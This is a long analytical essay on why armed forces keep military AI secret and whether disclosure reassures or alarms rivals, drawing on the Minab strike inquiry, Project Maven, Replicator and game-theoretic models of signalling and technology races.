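An armed force may not itself know whether AI helped choose a target. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Centcom's technology chief had said that AI helped identify the targets of that night's 85 strikes. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. If the second answer is right, Centcom could not have disclosed AI's role even to an ally, because it had kept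 no usable record.

### The same secrets elsewhere

Armed forces keep each kind of information in the table secret in other programmes too, though rarely all of it.

The Pentagon did not publish error rates or running delivery totals for any of the systems in its Replicator programme. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the programme in August 2023, saying the United States would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon later named some of the models, including the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone, but kept others secret, among them some naval craft and some counter-drone systems.

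An enemy can learn as much from a system's training data as from its error rate. In 2021 Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental program for finding missiles. Its developers had trained it on pictures from one angle, and it failed on pictures from another. It reported about 90% confidence in its answers but was right about 25% of the time. "It was confidently wrong," Air Force Times quoted Simpson as saying. An enemy who knew which angle the training pictures lacked would know how to park its launchers. Simpson could speak freely because the program was an experiment.

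Governments argue that rules of engagement should be secret because an enemy who knows when soldiers may fire will stay just short of that point. The Pentagon has published parts of its 2005 standing rules, including the passages on self-defence, but keeps more detailed sections secret. The argument for secrecy would also apply to a rule limiting the use of old intelligence. If Iran learned that American officers could not strike a site last photographed more than a year ago, it would try to hide sites from cameras for a year.

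The case for keeping approvals secret is weaker. President Barack Obama's 2013 procedures for approving drone strikes outside war zones stayed secret until 2016, when an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit forced the government to publish an edited version. It showed which officials reviewed a proposed strike and in what order, and knowing this would not obviously help an enemy fight better. The number of waivers granted under Directive 3000.09 is similar, since it would not identify any weapon. After Minab, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon similarly basic questions, including what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

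Armed forces usually keep investigations of failures secret, at first because they are unfinished and later because they describe intelligence methods. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. The full investigation was classified, but officials admitted the mistake after 19 days, once reporters had reconstructed the attack, and a general publicly summarised the findings in early November.

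The terms on which companies supply military AI tend to become public through disputes. A US government court brief disclosed in June 2026 that Project Maven also used Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Israel has not published the full terms of Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to its government. Without seeing such terms, a foreign government cannot tell whether a company could cut off a system during a war.

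### Revealing what deters and hiding what can be countered

*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, offers an explanation for this mixture of boasting and secrecy. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, but once a state reveals it, an enemy can look for a way to defeat it. Green and Long argue that states reveal capabilities that deter and hide those that an enemy could counter once it knew of them.

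Suppose a navy has a swarm of 600 drones. It values the deterrence from announcing that number at 10 points, and expects to lose 50 points if the enemy finds an effective defence. If the announcement creates a 10% chance of that, the expected loss is 5 points, so the navy gains 5 points by announcing. Also publishing the drones' radio frequencies might add only 1 point of deterrence while raising the chance to 90%, which would increase the expected loss by 40 points. The navy should therefore announce the number and keep the frequencies secret.

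Replicator fits this pattern closely, because the Pentagon wanted China to worry about thousands of drones without learning how to stop them. But the theory fits a swarm less well the faster its software changes. If engineers can replace the drones' coordination rules every month, an enemy that learns this month's rules gains little from them by next year. The navy could safely publish more about old software than about an old submarine, whose noise stays much the same for decades, but armed forces seldom make that distinction.

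A targeting system partly fits the theory. American officials advertise Maven's speed, which might discourage an enemy, and say much less about its accuracy. Airwars reports that snow, thick foliage and decoys hinder the system, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert where weather abruptly changes the landscape. If Iran had a table of such results, it could choose the best places for its decoys. But any army facing aircraft already uses decoys, so withholding the table protects the system less than it might seem.

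The theory also assumes that a state decides what to reveal with its enemies in mind, but some of the most specific information about Maven comes from Palantir, a company with products to sell. Its representatives discussed automation with Janes, a defence publisher. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes from this discussion how parts of the platform can be automated so far that a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. A foreign planner learns from this how far targeting can be automated, whether or not the Pentagon wanted that known.

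### Enough to reassure, enough to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must show a rival enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and often the same information does both. In one of their cases, Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites, and the government had reason to fear that what the inspectors saw would help the United States bomb Iraq.

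The argument works well at first for a drone swarm. Suppose the navy promises to keep no more than 200 drones beside the strait. Its neighbour can confirm this only by visiting the sheds where they are stored, and once it knows the locations it could destroy most of the swarm in one morning. Moving the drones by lorry every night would protect them from such an attack, but the neighbour's count would be out of date by the next morning. The navy will therefore find it difficult to make its drones both hard to bomb and easy to count.

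The danger is different with a targeting system. To convince China that Maven did not list Chinese nuclear command posts for attack, the United States would have to show Chinese officers the target list. They would learn which of their sites the Americans had found and could move whatever was there. The United States would then find it harder to attack China, though it would not itself be easier to attack. This is closer to the loss that Green and Long describe. The list also would not reassure Beijing for long, since American staff could add a command post minutes after the officers left. There may be no amount of information about such software that is both safe to share and enough to reassure the other side.

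Green and Long's theory is about secret capabilities, and Coe and Vaynman's is about failed arms control. Neither explains why the Pentagon would hide details of a mistake, such as how long an officer looked at the entry for a school. A foreign government would find this detail useful, but could not use it to bomb a shed or place a decoy.

### Protecting a capability or avoiding embarrassment

Some of the secrecy over Minab could have an innocent explanation. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November, and a full report would probably describe how Centcom stores and checks intelligence. If Iran learned which kinds of database entries went unchecked for years, it could move missile launchers to sites listed as harmless. The inquiry also had to cover everyone from planners to the crews who fired, which takes time.

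This case supports cutting paragraphs from the report, but not withholding all of it. Five kinds of evidence could help to separate the motives.

1. **Use to an enemy.** The number of missiles that hit the school would tell Iran little, since Iranians have examined the rubble. The date of the last photograph that officers consulted would tell it more.
2. **Selective openness.** Whitworth, the agency's former director, disclosed how many decisions Maven can make in an hour. If speed is safe to disclose, a yearly total of confirmed mistakes should usually be safe too.
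3. **Who is refused.** Members of the defence committees can read classified reports. In July the senators wrote that Congress had still not received this one, so the Pentagon was keeping it from people who could lawfully see the secrets in it.
4. **Timing.** No military secret loses its value on election day. If officials did plan to wait for the midterms, as Bloomberg reported, at least that part of the delay was political.
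5. **Repair.** A flaw is worth hiding while an enemy can still exploit it. Centcom has reportedly tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and uses more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The better the repair, the less an account of the old fault would help Iran.

Most of this evidence suggests that embarrassment is a large part of the reason for the Minab delay, though some of it comes from unnamed sources. Earlier practice also supports this explanation. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the Navy published an edited report within seven weeks. According to The New Arab, a source told CNN after Minab that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

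The *Vincennes* report also illustrates the risk that officials who edit a report to protect a sensor will make cuts to protect themselves. It did not disclose that the ship had been in Iranian waters, which reporters revealed in 1992. Iran knew where the ship had been, so the omission kept the fact mainly from Americans.

Legal risk may also lead states to withhold information, alongside military secrecy and embarrassment. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in two strikes, including the one on Minab, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Lawyers might advise officials to say nothing that could be used in a prosecution. To a foreign government, this silence looks much like silence from embarrassment, because neither protects a weapon.

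The Pentagon did not publish how many Replicator drones it had, which kept China uncertain about its strength and could also hide a shortfall. The programme's deadline passed in August 2025, and press reports put deliveries in the hundreds, far below the thousands promised. Officials would have had good reason to announce that they had met the target, so Chinese analysts probably inferred from their silence that they had not.

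A military that seems to be withholding information may also not have it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of AI-assisted operations afterwards. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Hegseth had cut Centcom's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. With one person checking, Centcom may have no reliable count of Maven's mistakes. An outside government could test this by asking whether the military records AI's role in each strike, since the answer wouldn't reveal how the AI works. Project Maven's agency has already created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products.

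Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over the investigation. According to the radio station WOKV, senators put a clause in the annual defence bill that would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until lawmakers receive the unredacted report. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and could subpoena it. If an edited version appears, the cuts will be evidence of the Pentagon's motives. Removing the names of satellites and databases but keeping the sequence of warnings and approvals would be consistent with protecting capabilities. If the report describes the technology in detail but omits the approvals, readers will have good reason to think the Pentagon was protecting its officials.

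## Whether transparency reduces or feeds suspicion

If the Pentagon published its full report on the Minab strike, an officer in Beijing might be reassured that the Americans investigate their mistakes, or alarmed that their commanders trusted software that was wrong. Political scientists have argued for decades over which reaction to expect. Some think better information can ease the security dilemma, while others point to crises and arms races in which knowing more left governments worse off.

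### The case for reassurance

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defence. A state has little to fear from a neighbour that builds only fortresses. But a drone over a strait could guard a harbour or sink a frigate, and outsiders cannot see which its owner intends. If the owner could convince its neighbours that the drone was there to guard the harbour, both sides could avoid buying weapons that neither wanted.

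A state's claim that its drones are for defence is weak evidence, because a state planning an attack would say the same. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarises several steps that theorists have proposed as more convincing. A state can cut military spending, pass up an easy chance to expand or invest mainly in defensive technology. Such restraint is harder for an expansionist state than for a peaceful one, because the expansionist state gives up conquests that it wanted.

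### What a published policy is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why a signal that is easy for hostile states to send is weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose a government thinks a rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile. Benign states publish a policy on autonomous weapons 90% of the time, and hostile states, which also like to look responsible, publish one 80% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 45 benign states and 40 hostile ones would publish. The chance that a rival with a published policy is benign is therefore 45 in 85, or about 53%, barely higher than the 50% the government started with.

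Suppose that 60% of benign states let foreign officers visit their drone bases at short notice, but only 10% of hostile states do, because such visits would be risky for a state planning a surprise attack.

| | Benign states that do it | Hostile states that do it | Chance that a state doing it is benign | Chance that a state not doing it is benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a policy** | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 53% | 33% |
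| **Allow visits to drone bases** | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 86% | 31% |

The percentages are invented, but similar numbers would show the same pattern. Publishing a policy improves a state's reputation by only three points, while failing to publish one lowers it by 17. Easy disclosures are therefore more useful for exposing the few states that refuse than for reassuring others about the many that comply. This supports making publication normal, although a silent state may simply lack the staff to write anything.

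The visits are much more informative, but they do not make every state look better. Twenty of the 50 benign states refuse them, perhaps because their few bases would be easy to bomb, and their neighbours trust them less as a result. Average trust across all 100 states stays at 50%. Transparency that provides a good signal therefore reduces suspicion of some rivals while feeding suspicion of others.

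A state cannot easily make up for easily sent signals by sending more of them, because a hostile government willing to publish one reassuring policy would probably publish many. With these numbers, about 15 published documents would match one offer of visits only if each document were independent evidence.

Even without action to back it up, a statement can matter when it contains bad news. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can find allies, build up its forces or strike first, as well as fight or back down. In this model, statements alone can change what others believe about a state's intentions. A government that announced that its drones choose their own targets would give its neighbours a reason to arm, so they would have little reason to think it was lying. A promise of restraint is harder to believe because making it carries no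 such risk.

### Building trust in steps

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Western governments could observe the tank withdrawals that followed.

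Yoder and Haynes describe a version of Kydd's model in which two states each choose whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. They use these payoffs:

| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | The other exploits it | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign state** | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Hostile state** | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In a single round, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign. But the states play twice, and the first round can be for smaller stakes. Suppose each thinks the other is only 20% likely to be benign. A benign state will still risk cooperating in the first round if that round is worth less than about 67% of the second, because success would make cooperation possible in the second. A hostile state will also cooperate at first if the first round is worth less than 40% of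 the second, because it would rather wait and cheat when more is at stake. Between 40% and 67%, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so doing so proves that a state is benign.

In Kydd's model, benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. If the chance that the other side is benign falls to 10%, the stakes in the first round must be between 20% and 25% of those in the second. Diplomats cannot measure stakes that precisely. A published policy on autonomous weapons probably falls below the lower limit, since a hostile state loses little by issuing one.

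Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, where players could communicate only by choosing whether to cooperate. As Kydd predicted, players with benign goals identified each other most easily when the stakes were moderate, but they cooperated far less than the model predicts. Even the most credible signals left players quite unsure of each other, benign pairs often competed, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. These results give some support to "offensive realists", who argue that states must assume the worst about each other. The players were not military leaders, but there is no obvious reason to expect military leaders to be more trusting.

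In the model, each player always sees whether the other cooperated in the first round, so it fits military AI measures better when a rival can observe compliance. Keeping drones 10 kilometres from a rival navy's ships all summer could be a first step, since that navy can see whether they stayed away. Even a sincere promise to remove the drones' targeting software could not start the process, because the navy has no way to see whether the software was removed.

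### Costly signals about software

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner examined how governments and companies could send costly signals about AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Washington think tank CSET. They sorted the signals into four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that leaders would pay a price for breaking.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that a state pays at the start, for example by building test facilities.
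- **Instalment costs** fall due over time, as with continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs** are costs that a state pays at first but can recover later, for example by investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

In a commercial example from the report, Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product, giving up an early lead to avoid adding to a race. The report relies on such case studies and does not measure whether any rival armed force believed a signal.

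Test facilities show why the idea is hard to apply to weapons. A hostile navy wants its drones to work just as much as a benign one does, so both have reason to pay for good tests. An expensive test range therefore suggests that a navy is careful, but not that it is peaceful. This is still useful to the captain in the strait, who fears a mistake as well as an attack. But the Pentagon has weakened even this signal by proposing deep cuts to its testing office.

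Tying hands works only if someone can hold leaders to the promise, as a newspaper did when it questioned Al Carns about British policy.

### When openness adds noise

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord made an influential case against transparency in 1999. They studied seven international crises between 1812 and 1969. They judged that neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. According to *Too Much Information*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of their findings, openness often made crises worse, though its effect on the outbreak of the First World War was unclear. In one crisis, a lack of openness seems to have helped ease tensions.

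Finel and Lord's explanation is that an open society produces too many signals. Before the war of June 1967, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in the press, which emphasised both the most belligerent statements by Israeli leaders and the divisions in Israeli public opinion. Nasser could therefore find support for whatever he already believed, and he concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over territory on the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Leaders kept talking in secret, but Finel and Lord think that without transparency the crisis might never have started.

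Noise can weaken even a costly signal. In the earlier example, a rival that allowed visits to its drone bases had an 86% chance of being benign. Suppose the watching government misjudges 30% of the rivals that allow proper visits and 30% of those that don't. It would then believe that 27 of the 50 benign states and 17 of the 50 hostile ones had allowed visits. The chance that an apparently open rival was benign would fall to 61%.

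American policy on military AI is noisy in this way. A Chinese analyst can draw on the 2023 directive, a presidential memorandum calling for faster deployment, a new command named after autonomous warfare, and three versions from Scott Bessent of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. An analyst who expects the worst can cite the memorandum and the new command, while one who hopes for restraint can cite the directive and Bessent's statements. Another document would not help much unless it explained how all of these fit together.

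The study has limits as evidence against disclosure. Finel and Lord looked only at crises, so they could not count the crises that openness had prevented. They also studied the noise of a free press more than deliberate disclosure by armed forces. A briefing between defence ministries under the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum would be closer to the secret exchanges that helped in 1898. Finel and Lord think that transparency may be good on balance. Lord writes elsewhere that it may help prevent conflict in some cases but is "unlikely to be an easy route to peace".

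### When doubt takes the place of weapons

A weak state may have a good reason to keep its rivals uncertain about whether it is armed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that can pay to acquire advanced weapons, such as nuclear arms. The big power may be a dove that would not attack a normal opponent, a hawk that will attack in any case, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. Inspectors can accurately determine whether the small power is armed, at little cost, but the small power can refuse to let them in.

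A simple example with invented numbers shows how secrecy can keep the small power from arming. Suppose it loses 100 points if it is attacked and 20 if it buys weapons. If others know whether it is armed, the chance of attack is 40% when it is unarmed and zero when it is armed. It expects to lose 40 points unarmed and 20 armed, so it buys the weapons. If others don't know, doubt deters most opportunists, and the chance of attack is 10% either way. It then expects to lose 10 points unarmed and 30 armed, so it doesn't buy them. The doubt is reasonable because the big power knows that some small states would arm in any case.

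This result holds only for some values in Baliga and Sjöström's model. If the weapons cost 50 points instead of 20, the small power would not buy them even with everything in the open, and inspections would do no harm. Secrecy also leads to serious mistakes. Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction by 2003, but Saddam Hussein had refused to remove all doubt because he thought that revealing this would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States still invaded that year.

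For military AI, the cost of arming matters most. Suppose the small power already owns piloted drones, and an update that lets them choose their own targets costs 1 point. If the update would reduce the damage from an attack by 30 points, and the chance of attack is 10%, it is worth 3 points on average, so the navy would install it in secret. Doubt might therefore persuade a small state not to buy a swarm of 600 drones, but it would do little to stop the state from upgrading drones it already had. Inspectors also could not settle the matter as they do in the model, because the owner could change the software after they left.

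A state with two rivals has a further reason for ambiguity. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a state whose first adversary would attack if it looked weak, while the second would strike early if it seemed to be growing strong. Revealing its strength clearly would provoke one of them, so under some conditions, which depend on how hawkish the rivals are and how good their intelligence is, the state does best to say nothing. Many states that might publish a count of their armed drones have more than one neighbour to worry about, and all of those neighbours would see the same figure in a public register.

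### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

Another objection concerns safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

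A team that wins safely gets 1 point, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 point minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
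|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capability up to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, more knowledge means more danger. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader with a smaller lead must take more risk to avoid being overtaken. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% risk of disaster, while one that is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. The danger then comes mainly from a weak team winning, which happens only when both teams are weak.

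The exception is the second row, where enmity is lower and capability matters less. There, a race is safer if each team knows both teams' capabilities than if it knows only its own. In both rows, the race is safest if neither team knows either capability, but no government could avoid knowing its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the earlier model more realistic by adding luck. A higher score now improves a state's chances rather than guaranteeing a win, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning, and one with a lead of 0.5 has about a 95% chance. In the paper's main example, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and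 more dangerous when it is above 6. At low decisiveness, luck matters a lot and a state gains little by cutting corners, so it has less reason to do so even if its rival is close behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proving it, that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officers believed they were far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If Moscow had credibly disclosed its real strength, the race might have been slower. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and none of its rivals raced to match it because they did not know how far it had got. Each case fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose only one for each combination of secrecy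 and closeness, so the cases explain the theory more than they test it.

Both models fit a race to build one extremely powerful AI system better than they fit most military AI. Ship-recognition software has no endpoint that one side can reach first. One navy's drones may be better this year and another's the next, and neither gains a permanent advantage by fielding a version a month early. In 2021, CNAS similarly compared the military adoption of AI more to the routine adoption of computers than to an arms race. The spending and urgency of 2026 make that comparison less convincing, but a small lead in drone software is still unlikely to decide who dominates the world.

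In other ways the models may be too optimistic. They assume that a disaster hurts every state equally, which gives each one a reason to be careful. But if a badly tested drone sinks a foreign trawler, most of the harm falls on the foreigners. The basic models also assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but both navies' drones would be flying over the strait. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which both states affect the risk and found it more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

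The models are also about knowing how capable a rival is. They do not cover outlines of legal reviews or advice on testing, which show how careful a state is without showing how far ahead it is. The models therefore give states reason to be cautious about publishing benchmark results or demonstrating a new swarm, but not to hide a review procedure. States may not be able to keep their capabilities secret for long. CNAS suggested that AI could improve intelligence analysis enough for states to judge each other's strength much more easily, though it could also make strength harder to judge by moving more of it into software.

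### What happened when institutions supplied the facts

Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, looked for the effects of transparency in the Concert of Europe (the meetings at which the great powers managed crises from 1814) and in four UN peacekeeping missions. He traced how information affected events in each case and rated the effects from weak to strong.

| Case | How far transparency reduced unfounded fears | Main circumstances |
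|---|---|---|
| **Concert of Europe** | Weakly | Governments used their meetings to bargain and threaten |
| **Cyprus** | Weakly to moderately | Deep mutual suspicion |
| **Golan Heights** | Weakly to moderately | Both sides already had good intelligence |
| **Namibia** | Moderately to strongly | Many rumours, few reliable sources |
| **Cambodia** | Moderately to strongly | The same |

The best results came from elections. Some Cambodians suspected that the pencils for marking ballots contained radio beacons that would reveal their votes to satellites. UN broadcasts helped to dispel such rumours, and turnout reached 90%. In Cyprus, by contrast, each side saw the other working on fortifications along the buffer zone and wondered whether it was making permitted repairs or strengthening them in breach of the rules. According to a 2005 draft of Lindley's first chapter, suspicion was so deep that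 peacekeepers might be unable to calm it, whatever they reported.

At the Concert, information worked as a threat. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, which were claiming Poland and Saxony. The British foreign secretary told the tsar about it the next day, and Russia then made Prussia back down. The disclosure prevented a war by showing the tsar how strong the opposition was, but it did not make anyone less suspicious. Armed forces that demonstrate new drones may also hope to deter opponents by showing their strength.

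Lindley concludes that transparency was moderately helpful overall and rarely harmful. It reduces fear best when people are somewhat misinformed, are not too prejudiced to listen and lack other good sources. The United States and China only partly meet these conditions. Each has a powerful intelligence service and is deeply suspicious of the other, which makes it harder for transparency to reduce fear. But their intelligence services are probably least certain about how the other side's software behaves, so disclosure can still add information there.

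None of these studies observed an armed force reacting to a rival's disclosures about its AI. Yoder and Haynes's players had no weapons, and Lindley's peacekeepers were often calming voters rather than military commanders. Researchers could test the question more directly with a wargame in which naval officers meet the same drone several times. One group would know only the drone's type, a second would also have read its owner's policy, and a third would have watched it obey an order to break off. If all three groups opened fire equally often, the disclosures would have failed in their main purpose.

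### Which disclosures are likely to calm a rival

Statements of intent usually fail to reassure other states because they are easy to fake. Disclosing a capability can be convincing but still cause alarm. Suppose a navy truthfully announces a swarm of 600 autonomous drones, and its neighbour had thought there was a 50% chance that the navy was benign. If the neighbour believes that 60% of hostile states would build such a swarm but only 20% of benign ones would, its estimate falls to 25%. But benign states may build swarms just as often out of fear, including fear of the neighbour's own weapons. In that case the estimate should stay at 50%, and a neighbour that overlooks this fear will become more suspicious than the evidence justifies.

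The navy could make this mistake less likely by making the swarm harder to use in a surprise attack when it discloses it. For example, it could store the drones two days' travel from the border and let foreign officers visit them there. The neighbour would then learn about the capability and also get a signal of the navy's intent, since a navy planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to accept these limits. This arrangement would reveal where the drones are, so the navy would probably need a similar offer in return.

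One-sided disclosure makes sense when it does the state little harm or when the state wants to start a process, as Gorbachev did. It is riskier when it shows a rival that the rival is only slightly behind, because the race models predict the most corner-cutting in that situation. A trade may work better. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both states would lose by breaking it. In the strait, the stronger navy could offer test methods for safety functions if the weaker one agreed not to arm drones that it could not recall.

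Timing matters most for disclosures about accidents. If a navy's drone attacks a frigate, the navy will say that the drone malfunctioned, whether or not it did. Shoker and colleagues point out that this claim is more believable if the navy disclosed the fault beforehand. Suppose it had warned a year earlier that its drones sometimes turn towards ships in heavy jamming, and the attack fits that description. If half of real malfunctions fit the warning but only a tenth of deliberate attacks do, an observer who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the chance of an accident at 83%.

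A hostile navy could stage an attack that matched the fault it had warned about. If 40% of deliberate attacks fitted the description, the chance that a matching incident was an accident would be only 56%, so investigators would also need the drone's records. An honest navy worries that an enemy would use the warning to provoke the fault. It could instead give a sealed description to a neutral government, which would open it only after an incident. The date on the envelope would prove that the navy had not invented the fault afterwards, but the navy could still have tampered with the drone.
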